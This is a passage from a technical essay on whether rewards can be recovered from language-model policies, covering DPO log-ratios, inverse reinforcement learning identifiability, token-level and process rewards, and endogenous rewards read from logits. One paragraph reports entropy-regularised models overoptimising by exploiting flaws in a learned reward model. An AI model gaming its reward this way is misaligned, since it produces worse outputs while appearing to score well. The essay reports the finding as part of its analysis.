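With β = 0.1, a value used in earlier projects, the Mistral model's probabilities ranked the responses no better than chance, although its log-ratios ranked them correctly 72% of the time. This is the rank reversal from the running example, seen in real data. The gap narrows as β falls, as expected from the formula for the optimum, because the reference then contributes less to β log π. But at β = 0.005, the Tulu 2 model's output degenerated. GPT-4 judged which responses were better, so the percentages measure agreement with GPT-4, not accuracy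 about a known reward.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports a similar weakness in released models, including Llama 2 Chat and Gemma. On most preference datasets, the models' probabilities were poor at ranking preferred responses above less preferred ones, whether or not they were normalized by response length.

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral without a reference, replacing the log-ratio in the DPO loss with β log π and adding no correction for length. They tried several values of β for each method and reported the best. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 7.57 before training, 16.25 with DPO and 12.84 without a reference. The model trained without a reference wrote responses about twice as long as the DPO model's, but its probabilities ranked 69.7% of the held-out pairs correctly, compared with 60.5% for the best-scoring DPO model.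 This is as expected, because its training fitted those probabilities to preferences directly, and it shows why the same formula can work well on one model and badly on another.

Another variant used the starting model as the reference but did not give it the prompt, so the score of a response was β log(π(y|x)/p(y)). The resulting model scored 13.63. To recover the reward from this model correctly, an outsider would need to know both which reference the developers used and what input they gave it.

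The reference also may not be the starting model, though that is the obvious guess. Mistral scored higher, at 20.25, when Liu and colleagues used a stronger Mistral model as the reference, and Tulu 2 improved from 10.46 to 11.17 with Llama 3 70B as the reference. So developers can have good reasons to choose a reference other than the model they are training.

Both these experiments trained on a fixed set of comparisons. Çağatan and Akgün instead trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text by generating new summaries and scoring them with a learned reward model. They compared two adjustments to the reward. One subtracted the usual KL penalty, β log(π/π_ref), and the other rewarded entropy by subtracting (β/|y|) log π. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' summaries against reference summaries.

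At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL-penalised models trained stably, while all the entropy-regularised ones overoptimised, exploiting flaws in the reward model and writing worse summaries. At 10⁻⁷, the entropy-regularised 1B and 6.9B models trained stably, but no 2.8B model beat its starting point, even at half that rate. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so the 2.8B result could be chance. They attribute the instability to the lack of a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back. The entropy bonus grows when a response becomes less likely, so it doesn't have this effect.

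Neither paper tries to recover a reward, and a higher win rate is not evidence that a reward is easier to identify. But the instability affects whether the reward can be recovered from the policy. If entropy-regularised training converged, r − (β/|y|) log π would be equal for all responses to a prompt, since otherwise the updates would keep shifting probability towards responses with a higher value. The reward would then be β times the average log-probability per token, plus a constant for each prompt. In the unstable runs, the policy was changing by increasing amounts, so this relation need not have held.

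It is doubtful even for the stable runs. The 1B model did about as well with the entropy coefficient set to zero, and the objective then has no full-support optimum to invert. A low learning rate probably stabilized that model by keeping it near its starting point, so its log-probabilities would still largely reflect the starting model.

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that a reference might matter less when training on a fixed dataset. In DPO, the reference contributes log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] to each comparison between a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. During DPO training of the 1B model, this quantity stayed within a fairly narrow range, much like SimPO's fixed margin. But they plotted batch averages, which can be steady even if individual pairs vary widely. Inferring the reward gap between two particular responses requires the value for that pair.

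## Rewards for single tokens and steps

The inversions so far treat a complete response as one action with one reward. Anyone with the trained policy and its reference can also compute a log-ratio for each token, and these add up to the log-ratio of the response. But an ambiguity much older than language models makes it hard to read each token's log-ratio as its reward, and so to conclude that training rewarded a particular word or step in a proof.

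### Immediate rewards and future value

In a sequential decision problem, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s′. For text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, often multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The soft value function V(s) is the best regularised return available from state s onwards. An action can be likely because it earns a high reward itself or because it leads to a state with a high value, and the action probabilities alone are not enough to distinguish these two causes.

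Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this from the designer's side. Designers often add intermediate rewards to help an agent learn faster, but these can change which behaviour is optimal. For example, a robot that gets a bonus for each step towards a door, and no penalty for stepping away, can collect bonuses forever by walking back and forth. Potential shaping avoids this by choosing a function Φ of the state and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. If Φ is minus the distance to the door and γ = 1, a step away from the door subtracts as much reward as a step towards it adds. The bonuses along any path add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, so a detour adds no bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every decision problem. Someone inferring rewards from optimal behaviour therefore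 cannot tell whether shaping was added.

### Every reward that fits a policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit a given policy under entropy regularisation. They assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a policy that gives every action positive probability. The observer knows the policy, γ, β and the probability T(s′|s,a) of each move. Theorem 1 states that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal with v as its value function:

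**r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′),**

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The terms in v are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over where the action might lead.

There can be only one such reward because the optimal policy satisfies β log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s), which gives r as soon as V is known. The harder part is to show that the reward in the formula really has v as its optimal value function. Let V be the optimal value function for that reward, and let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/β. Substituting the formula into the equation for V gives

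exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ E[g(s′)]).

In the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side is at least exp(γ min g). So min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ is below 1, min g cannot be negative. In the state where g is largest, the same argument shows that max g cannot be positive. Therefore g is zero everywhere and V = v.

Counting parameters gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The n missing numbers are the values v(s), one per state.

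Without regularisation the observer learns even less. If the agent always takes the single best action, any reward that is positive for that action and zero for the others would explain its behaviour. Cao and colleagues expect most of their results to carry over to continuous problems with some technical care. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the characterisation to general state spaces.

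Economists had already met this problem when estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices, such as whether to keep a job or leave it. In their standard model, a person picks the option with the highest sum of utility, expected future value and a random shock. With a common distribution for the shocks, this model gives the same choice probabilities as entropy regularisation. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that choices determine the utilities only once the researcher has fixed the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor and the utility of one reference option.

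The usual convention sets the utility of one action a₀ to zero in every state. In the notation above, this gives

v(s) = γ Σ T(s′|s,a₀) v(s′) − β log π(a₀|s),

which is n linear equations for n unknown values, with a single solution when γ is below 1. The convention does no harm to a description of present behaviour. But suppose a₀ is staying at home, and people value this more when they are ill. Setting it to zero in every state then distorts the utilities of the other actions, and forecasts of what people would do in a changed environment can be wrong.

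### Token rewards in text

Text is a simple case, because appending a token has a certain result and training usually does not discount. With a reference model, r + β log π_ref takes the place of r in the formula, so that

**r(s,a) = β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V(s) − V(s′).**

The proof above needs γ below 1, but for text of limited length one can instead work backwards from the end, because the value after the last token is zero. *From r to Q*, by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), uses this approach to show that each token-level reward corresponds to exactly one function Q(s,a), which is the reward plus β log π_ref plus the value of the next state. The proof relies on a text never returning to an earlier state. They also note that any language model's logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities, are an optimal Q for some reward. This is the starting point for what later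 work calls an endogenous reward. Adding the same number to every next-token logit after a given prefix changes Q and the rewards but not the policy.

Summing the token rewards of a response cancels every intermediate value, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum is therefore the log-ratio of the whole response plus V at the prompt, where V at the prompt equals the prompt constant β log Z(x).

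A two-token response might have log-ratio rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, with V set to zero at the prompt. If the state between the tokens has value 0, the token rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, but if it has value 2, they are −1.6 and 2.6. Both versions total 1.0 and produce the same policy, so an outsider cannot tell from either the total or the policy whether the first token is mildly good or quite bad.

The number of unknowns grows quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and responses of exactly two tokens, the model chooses a token in 50,001 states for each prompt. The token rewards therefore have 50,001 unknown constants per prompt, compared with one for the whole-response reward.

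To see what the token log-ratios measure, suppose that in the running example A is a single token, while B and C share their first token and differ in their second. The reference model gives the shared token a probability of 0.20, then gives B's second token 0.75 and C's 0.25. Training changes these probabilities to 0.493, 0.525 and 0.475.

| Token | Log-ratio | Reward if all of it comes at the end | Reward if the middle state has value 5 |
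|---|---|---|---|
| Only token of A | −0.456 | 0 | 0 |
| First token of B and C | 0.902 | 0 | −3.643 |
| Second token of B | −0.357 | 1 | 4.643 |
| Second token of C | 0.643 | 2 | 5.643 |

The last two columns use the true prompt constant of 0.456, so the totals are 0, 1 and 2. B's second token has a negative log-ratio because the reward of 1 that the developers gave there is less than the soft value after the shared token, 1.357. The shared token has the largest log-ratio in the table, even though the developers gave it no reward, because it can lead to B or C.

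The token log-ratio is thus an advantage, the change in expected return, including the regularisation, from choosing this token. Every reward in the equivalence class has the same advantages, so at an exact optimum the two models and β determine them with no unknown constant. Calling these advantages rewards amounts to setting V to zero everywhere, as if the model had been optimised only for the immediate reward of each token. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

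A natural version of the economists' convention here gives the end-of-text token zero reward after every prefix. The value of a prefix s is then V(s) = −β log[π(end|s)/π_ref(end|s)]. At the prompt, this is the same as giving an empty response zero reward. The convention is hard to defend at later prefixes, because stopping after a correct answer and stopping in the middle of a sentence would both get zero reward, and all the credit for a correct answer would have to go to earlier tokens.

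### What the token-level studies found

Rafailov and colleagues extend the DPO theorem to token rewards. They assume that preferences between responses to the same prompt follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each response scored by the sum of its token rewards, and that the value after the last token is zero. Under these assumptions, every class of token rewards related by potential shaping contains a reward made of log-ratios, and all members of the class predict the same preferences. DPO can therefore represent any token-level reward up to shaping, but it cannot identify which member of the class the annotators used.

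They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, then coloured each token by its log-ratio. In one post, someone asks for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and is offered $38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary to say that the offer was $250,000 and that the entry-level job was a management position. The log-ratios changed at the false statements and stayed about the same elsewhere. Two other examples, with an invented knee injury and an iPhone, gave similar results. Advantages should behave this way, since a false detail lowers the expected quality of the summary from that point on. But the evidence consists of a few hand-made cases, which the paper calls qualitative.

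The training data also constrain the token rewards less than one might expect from the theorem. The DPO loss depends only on the sum of the token log-ratios in each response. If the dataset is finite and the policy flexible enough, a policy with log-ratios of 0.6 and 0.4 on a two-token training response fits as well as one with 0.4 and 0.6. How the sum divides between tokens then depends on how the network generalises.

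A further experiment used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses and extends them. Searching for the highest total of reward, reference term and final value is equivalent to searching for the highest probability under the optimal policy, because the intermediate values cancel. With five beams, the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10 to 15 percentage points on 256 test posts. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. The search gives the same result for every reward in the class, so the gain is not evidence for any particular set of token rewards.

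Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, want to score the steps of mathematical solutions. A process reward model normally needs a label for every step, which is expensive. They instead train on whether the final answer is correct, and assume that the outcome reward has the form β log(π/π_ref). Their main proposition concerns the sum of log-ratios up to step t. This sum equals

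β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where r(y) is the log-ratio reward of the complete response and the average is over ways in which the reference model might finish it. In the proof, the reference probabilities of the continuation cancel, leaving the trained probabilities, which sum to one. In the running example, the formula gives 0.902 after the shared token, as in the table. An ordinary average of the two outcomes would be 0.794, and the better outcome is 1.544. The soft average always lies between these two, and a smaller β moves it towards the better outcome. The reward of a step is the change in this sum.

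The proposition holds for any two language models with positive probabilities, however they were trained. It shows that the partial sums forecast the total log-ratio. Whether that total measures correctness depends on the training, which here started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used 33,000 mathematical problems with eight solutions each.

Yuan and colleagues tested the step rewards by using them to choose among 4, 16 or 64 candidate solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. They scored each solution by its lowest step reward. Using the DPO version, they selected correct solutions 50.4% of the time, averaged over the three models that wrote the candidates. Their own implementation of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps by sampling many continuations, reached 47.8%. It took about 39 times as much computation as a version of the step rewards trained with a cross-entropy loss. Adding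 step labels to the DPO version did not improve it, though the labels were noisy.

The lowest-step rule depends on how a total is divided into steps. In the two-token example, the lowest reward is 0.4 in one version and −1.6 in the other. The result therefore gives some support for using advantages to score steps. But accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers dropped the reference model and used only the trained model's probabilities, which changes the totals as well as the steps. Because such a large change had so little effect on accuracy, the result is weak evidence about the reward for each step.

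Another of their measurements suggests that the log-ratios were unreliable outside the candidate solutions. When the DPO-trained model solved the problems itself, its accuracy was 25.8%, compared with 45.2% for the reference model. If both figures held for answers sampled from the full distributions, π/π_ref would average 0.57 over the reference model's correct answers and 1.35 over its wrong ones. A few wrong answers with very high ratios could cause this even if most correct answers had higher ratios than most wrong ones. So a log-ratio can help choose among a few dozen solutions and still be a poor measure of correctness over everything the model might write.

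Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) claim a uniqueness result for token rewards in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*. They give every prefix its own reward and assume that the probability of preferring one response to another is a product of Bradley-Terry probabilities, one for each position. They then prove that, among all rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt and the preceding tokens, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref) for single tokens.

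Potential shaping would add f before the token and subtract the corresponding value after it. This grouping only adds f, so the added terms do not cancel along a response. In the running example, adding 1 to the rewards of both second tokens raises the totals of B and C to 2 and 3 but leaves A at 0. This changes the predicted preferences and the policy that maximises the total reward. The result therefore identifies a unique member of a group whose members are not equivalent for an agent that looks ahead.

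The paper's token-by-token policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales after every prefix. If the reward comes only at the end, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.105 and 0.095, because the first token's probabilities don't change. The optimal probabilities are 0.507, 0.259 and 0.234. Oi and colleagues argue that their construction preserves the optimum, but in their argument they rescale once, over complete responses. The two procedures agree if the token rewards are already the log-ratios, which include the future value.

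Dividing responses into 256 segments raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the GSM8K arithmetic problems from 64.4% with DPO to 68.1%, and three other models also improved. These gains do not make the resulting token scores easier to interpret, because the loss compares each segment of the preferred solution with the segment in the same position in the rejected one. The loss falls when the preferred solution's segment has the higher log-ratio, even if that segment contains a mistake.

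The scores also changed during training. In a Llama 3 8B model trained on mathematics, the gap between preferred and rejected solutions was largest at first in the middle and later parts of the responses. It then shifted towards the beginning, and by late training it was concentrated at the end. Oi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning which steps matter. But the preferences stayed the same throughout, so the position of the gap at any one checkpoint reflects the stage of training as much as the reward.

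### Assumptions that could settle the step rewards

The simplest assumption is that every token except the last has a reward of zero, so the last token's reward is the log-ratio for the whole response plus the prompt constant. For many models this is true by design. In the classic form of training on human preferences, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the reward model scores the complete response and the algorithm assigns that score to the last token. But an outsider can learn this only from the developers, because any total reward can be assigned to the last token. Every policy with full support is therefore compatible with the assumption, including one whose developers rewarded individual steps.

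One can also assume that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if an agent can reach both in one step from the same state. When each action has a deterministic result, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Such chains may well connect all the states in a maze with many crossing paths, but they do not in text, because each prefix has only one predecessor and is linked only to prefixes that differ from it in the last token. In the running example, one can add any number to the reward for reaching the state after the shared token and subtract it from the rewards for completing B and C without changing anything observable. A reward on prefixes is as flexible as a reward on tokens, since each new prefix includes the token the model chose.

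Rafailov and colleagues show that their correspondence between rewards and Q also holds for denoising in diffusion models, where the state is the prompt, the current noisy image and the step number. Unlike a text prefix, an image can be reached from many predecessors if the sampler adds noise, so all the images at one step are linked. By the same reasoning as for finite problems, a state-only reward would then be identifiable up to one constant per denoising step. The assumption that the reward is state-only could turn out to be false here, unlike in text, because it requires the log-ratios to split into a part that depends on the old image and a part that depends on the new one.

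Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward function doesn't change over time and that the agent acts for a fixed number of steps. With one step left, the agent has no future to plan for, so its action probabilities show differences in immediate reward. With more steps left, the probabilities in the same state also reflect future value, and comparing the two sets of probabilities can separate immediate reward from future value. Cao and colleagues extend this analysis from deterministic actions to actions with random results, and to any known final reward. In one of their examples, an agent can move from A to B or C, from B to A, and from C to B. Round trips from A take two or three steps, and a horizon of seven steps is enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

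This method works only if the agent can return to a state with a different number of steps left. Cao and colleagues note that if the agent never returns to its starting state, adding a constant to all the rewards there doesn't affect any decision. A language model never returns to an earlier prefix as it writes a text, and the length of a prefix already shows how many tokens the model has written. Requiring the reward to be constant over time therefore doesn't rule out any candidate rewards. Assuming that a token's reward depends only on, say, the previous ten tokens would help, since such short contexts recur, but it would exclude a reward for answering a question asked a page earlier. Cao and colleagues also prove that, instead of making such assumptions, one can use a second policy trained on the same reward in a sufficiently different environment.

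Choosing the sparsest reward instead, meaning one with the fewest non-zero values, does not give a unique answer even in the running example. Each row below has totals of 0, 1 and 2 and two non-zero token rewards, and no reward with these totals has fewer.

| Only token of A | First token of B and C | Second token of B | Second token of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

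In longer texts, preferring sparse rewards tends to place them earlier. Suppose a correct answer can be followed by any of a thousand closing remarks, and every version earns 1. Rewarding the answer itself takes one non-zero reward, while rewarding the end of each text takes a thousand. The sparse version might assign credit sensibly, but it would be wrong about where the developers gave the reward.

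Assuming low rank is a similar preference for simplicity, applied to a table of rewards whose rows are combinations of a few patterns. Suppose a one-step problem has two states and three actions, with true rewards (0, 1, 2) in one state and (0, 2, 4) in the other. The second row is twice the first, so the table has rank one. The policy determines each row only up to an added constant. Adding 1 to the first row and 2 to the second gives (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6), which also has rank one and leads to the same policy. The table keeps rank one only if the constant added to the second row is twice the constant added to the first, so the assumption reduces two unknown constants to one but does not determine the reward.

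## Reading a reward from one language model's logits

A language model converts scores called logits into probabilities for the next token. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that these logits already contain a reward function, which anyone can read off without a reference model, preference data or further training. They call it the endogenous reward and claim that every model trained to predict the next token has one. Their derivation assumes a uniform reference, and they don't claim to recover the true reward, so their argument doesn't conflict with the fact that a single policy fits any reward.

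### From next-token prediction to a reward

The derivation starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains an expert's demonstrations. Li and colleagues assume that the expert maximises expected reward plus β times entropy (they write α for β). They use a method called inverse soft Q-learning, which searches for a function Q(s,a), the reward of a token plus the value of the state it leads to. The method chooses the Q that maximises

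Σ [ Q(s,a) − β log Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/β) ],

where the outer sum runs over all the tokens in the demonstrations and the inner sum over every token a′ that the expert could have written instead.

The quantity in brackets equals β log π(a|s) for the policy π proportional to exp(Q/β). So the method maximizes the probability of the demonstrations, as next-token training does. If training succeeds, β times the model's logits is a solution for Q, which is Li and colleagues' Proposition 1.

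An operation called the inverse soft Bellman operator turns Q into a reward by subtracting the value of the next state, V(s′), where V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β). Since Q(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s), the result is

**r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).**

Summed over a response, the intermediate values cancel. With the value after the last token set to zero, the total is

**r(response) = β log π(response) + V(prompt).**

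The endogenous reward of a complete response is therefore its log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, just as it is when one assumes a uniform reference model. The logits add only a way to divide this total between the tokens.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) derived the same equivalence at about the same time for models fine-tuned on demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty on the reward, partly to select one reward from the many that fit the demonstrations. Their derivation shows that the equivalence holds only without this penalty, which leaves the reward unique only up to potential shaping.

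They also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy, but the proof needs a strongly convex penalty, which the equivalence excludes. Another problem is that the proof assumes the learned policy matches the expert at the solution, which makes the gradient of the penalty zero there. If the penalty were the sum of squared rewards, for example, the solution would be zero reward everywhere, whatever the expert had done.

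### Same probabilities, different logits

Proposition 1 says that the logits are "a solution", and there are infinitely many others. Add any function c(s) of the preceding text to all the next-token values in state s, so that Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c(s). Every exp(Q/β) in that state is then multiplied by exp(c(s)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The policy and the training loss stay the same, but V(s) rises by c(s). The new reward is

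r′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c(s) − V(s′) − c(s′) = r(s,a) + c(s) − c(s′).

In the running example, B and C share their first token. The table shows the endogenous rewards of two networks with identical probabilities and β = 1. In the first network, each logit equals the token's log-probability. In the second, the logits after the shared token are 3 higher.

| Token | Probability | Reward, first network | Reward, second network |
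|---|---|---|---|
| Only token of A | 0.507 | −0.679 | −0.679 |
| First token of B and C | 0.493 | −0.708 | −3.708 |
| Second token of B | 0.525 | −0.645 | 2.355 |
| Second token of C | 0.475 | −0.744 | 2.256 |

Both networks give the same totals, but the shared token's reward is far lower in the second. The next-token loss doesn't favour either network. A real network has definite logits, so its endogenous reward is well defined, but the logits' overall level after each prefix depends on details such as initialisation and the path of training. Penalising large logits for numerical stability also changes the token rewards. Someone who sees only the probabilities can't compute V(s) − V(s′).

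Li and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, writing that it is impossible to approximate the true reward even with full knowledge of the expert's policy. They make no claim about the error in individual rewards and instead ask whether the endogenous reward can predict which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The shift doesn't affect this comparison, because it adds the same c(prompt) to both totals.

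Their Theorem 1 bounds the error in these comparisons. Suppose the model's log-probability for each token is within ε of the expert's, and responses have H tokens. Each response's total is then off by at most βHε, apart from the prompt constant, so the difference between two responses' totals is off by at most 2βHε. The Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so the predicted probability of preferring one response is off by at most βHε/2.

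This guarantee is weak for long responses. With β = 1 and 500 tokens, the bound reaches 1 when ε is 0.004, so it is uninformative for any ε at or above that. ε is also the largest error for any token after any possible prefix, including prefixes that nobody has written. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible states grows as the vocabulary size to the power H, so a learned reward has to generalise to text far from its training data. If people write some token once in a billion times and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, ε is at least 6.9.

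The theorem also assumes what matters most, that the expert is optimal for the reward that defines the true preferences. That reward's total for a response is the expert's log-probability of the response plus a constant that depends on the prompt. The theorem therefore shows that a model that closely imitates the expert's log-probabilities will compare responses similarly to the expert. Whether those comparisons reflect quality depends on the assumption about the expert.

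### Treating common text as good text

If we assume that an entropy-regularised expert with a uniform reference wrote the training text, then more common responses are better. Li and colleagues accept this consequence and say that a response common in the training data gets a higher likelihood and therefore a higher reward. No amount of text could refute the assumption, because every policy with full support is compatible with it.

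The assumption can give bad results. If 60% of the answers to a question about Australia's capital are "Sydney" and 40% are "Canberra", then with β = 1 the wrong answer gets a reward 0.41 higher than the right one. A wrong response can get the highest reward even when most people answer correctly. Suppose 90% of writers answer correctly, split evenly among 30 wordings, and the other 10% all use the same wrong wording. Each correct response has a probability of 3% and the wrong one has a probability of 10%, so the wrong one's reward is 1.20 higher than that of any correct response.

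Pretraining text also has many authors who want different things. If half the reviews of a film consist of the word "superb" and half of the word "dreadful", the two responses get equal rewards, even though no reviewer was indifferent. The inferred reward describes the mixture of authors and may not resemble any one author's goals.

The assumption is more plausible for a model fine-tuned on responses selected for quality, which is the setting Li, Vu and colleagues study. But even careful writers use common words more often than rare ones for reasons unrelated to quality.

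### How well it predicts preferences

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on RM-Bench. This benchmark presents pairs of responses and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. They compared it with methods that ask the same Qwen model to judge the responses in words, and with separately trained reward models. The table shows the accuracy of some of them, in per cent:

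| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Generative Verifier (same model) | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| GenRM-Pairwise (same model) | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

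The endogenous reward did much better than the others on chat, but only slightly better than guessing on maths and code, and no better than guessing on the hard pairs. Its lead of 0.1 points over the best trained model is too small to matter. Its average is 71.5 over the four domains and 70.2 over the three difficulty levels, a difference larger than the lead. The two averages should match, as they do for the trained models.

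These results are also only indirect evidence for the theory, which concerns next-token training. Qwen's developers followed that stage with preference training and reinforcement learning, so some of the accuracy could come from human preferences the model learned then. Comparing the model with its pretrained version would help separate the effects of the two stages, but the RM-Bench results don't include that comparison.

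The score in these experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. Li and colleagues discount later tokens, with γ between 0.93 and 0.95. *RMGAP*, which includes the endogenous reward among the methods it evaluates, weights the log-probability of the i-th token by 0.93^(i−1) and leaves out the values V. With these weights, the first 10 tokens of a long response carry about half the total weight and the first 50 about 97%. This reduces the penalty for length, but the final answer to a long calculation then hardly affects the score. The opening of a response often shows whether a model is refusing a dangerous request, so the discount might contribute to the high score on safety and the low one on maths. The trained reward models show a similar pattern, though, so the discount can't be the whole explanation.

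Discounting also breaks the cancellation that keeps shifts in the logits from affecting comparisons. With γ = 0.93 applied to the token rewards of the first network in the table above, A scores −0.679 and B scores −1.308. Lowering all the logits after the shared token by 10 doesn't change any probability, but it raises B's score to −0.608, ahead of A. Subtracting γV(s′) instead of V(s′) in each token's reward restores the cancellation, and dropping V, as *RMGAP* does, avoids the problem. But with either change, the total is a discounted sum of log-probabilities, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it.

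### What instructions add

The model's probabilities depend on its prompt, so an instruction changes the endogenous reward. Li and colleagues tested this on the Domain-Specific Preference dataset, which has different preferred responses for academic, business, literary and entertainment use. They gave the model a system prompt for one domain at a time and measured its accuracy on all four:

| Instruction | Academic data | Business data | Literature and art data | Entertainment data |
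|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 76.9% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 52.6% |
| Business | 65.1% | 69.2% | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| Literature and art | 32.0% | 32.9% | 63.0% | 36.1% |
| Entertainment | 30.4% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 72.1% |

Accuracy averaged 70% with the matching instruction and 46% with the others. No run omitted the instruction, so it is unclear how much the right one helps and how much a wrong one hurts. The instruction clearly has a large effect, which is useful for someone who wants a flexible judge. But it counts against the idea that the model contains a single reward, because the same logits produce nearly opposite rankings under different instructions.

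Li and colleagues also describe the Generative Verifier as a special case of their method. Its reward is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether a given answer to a question is correct. By their account, both this probability and the probability of the answer itself are endogenous rewards from the same model. The derivation does not determine which question to ask the model. On RM-Bench, the probability of the answer scores 25 points higher than the probability of "Yes" on chat and 8 points lower on the hard pairs.

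### Training a model on its own reward

Li and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward improves a bound on the model's error, meaning how far its average true reward falls below the expert's. The original model, which imitates the expert, has an error of at most the order of H²ε, because a small mistake can happen at any of the H tokens, and each mistake can lead to unfamiliar text in which the model loses reward on all the tokens that follow. After reinforcement learning, the bound is of the order of Hε.

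Apart from the prompt constant, the true and endogenous totals of any response differ by at most βHε. The new policy maximises the endogenous reward, so it scores at least as well as the expert on that reward. Switching between the true and endogenous rewards adds an error of at most βHε for each policy, which gives the linear bound of 2βHε on the new policy's error. This proof assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum, and it keeps the earlier premises about ε and the expert.

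A smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller error, since the original model's error may be far below its bound. The comparison also changes if we count entropy, which the expert is assumed to value. By the identity for J(π), the original model's reward plus β times its entropy is lower than the expert's by β times the model's KL divergence from the expert. This gap is at most βHε, so the original model already has a linear bound on the expert's objective.

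Reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward leaves the model unchanged if it includes the same entropy bonus, because the reward is constructed so that the original model is already optimal for it. Li and colleagues use this kind of argument to explain why a second round of training wouldn't help, since the model from the first round is already optimal for its own reward. With an entropy bonus of weight β, the argument also applies to the first round.

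Without the bonus, the optimal policy always gives the most probable response. Suppose the trained policy in the running example is both the expert and the original model. Reinforcement learning on its log-probabilities would then make it always answer A. The average log-probability of its answers under the original model would rise from −1.034 to −0.679, which counts as an improvement over the expert. But the developers' actual reward would fall from an average of 0.727 to 0.

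A KL penalty towards the original model makes the collapse less than total. If the penalty has weight κ, the optimum is proportional to π^(1 + β/κ). In their experiment, Li and colleagues set κ to 0.01. With β = 1, the exponent would be 101, and a response that was twice as likely as another would become 2^101 times as likely. (They used GRPO, which rescales the rewards, so the real exponent would be different.)

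They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the MATH dataset, with a frozen copy of the same model supplying the reward. Accuracy rose on all five mathematical benchmarks:

| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 19.0% | 42.3% | 63.0% | 12.1% | 28.4% | 33.0% |
| After | 20.4% | 49.4% | 67.4% | 22.8% | 34.2% | 38.8% |

Concentrating on likely responses could produce these gains without any hidden reward for correctness. If a model gives the right solution 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many mistakes, always giving the most likely solution raises its accuracy from 40% to 100%. If its most common solution is a mistake, this lowers its accuracy to zero. In the example Li and colleagues print, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. This is consistent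 with the model simply becoming less erratic.

The result would be easier to interpret with two controls that Li and colleagues do not report: searching for the original model's most likely solutions without training it, and training on an uninformative reward. They describe their results as initial, and warn that a model trained this way could reinforce its own biases by rewarding itself for false statements that fit the patterns it has learned.

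### Attempts to correct the reward

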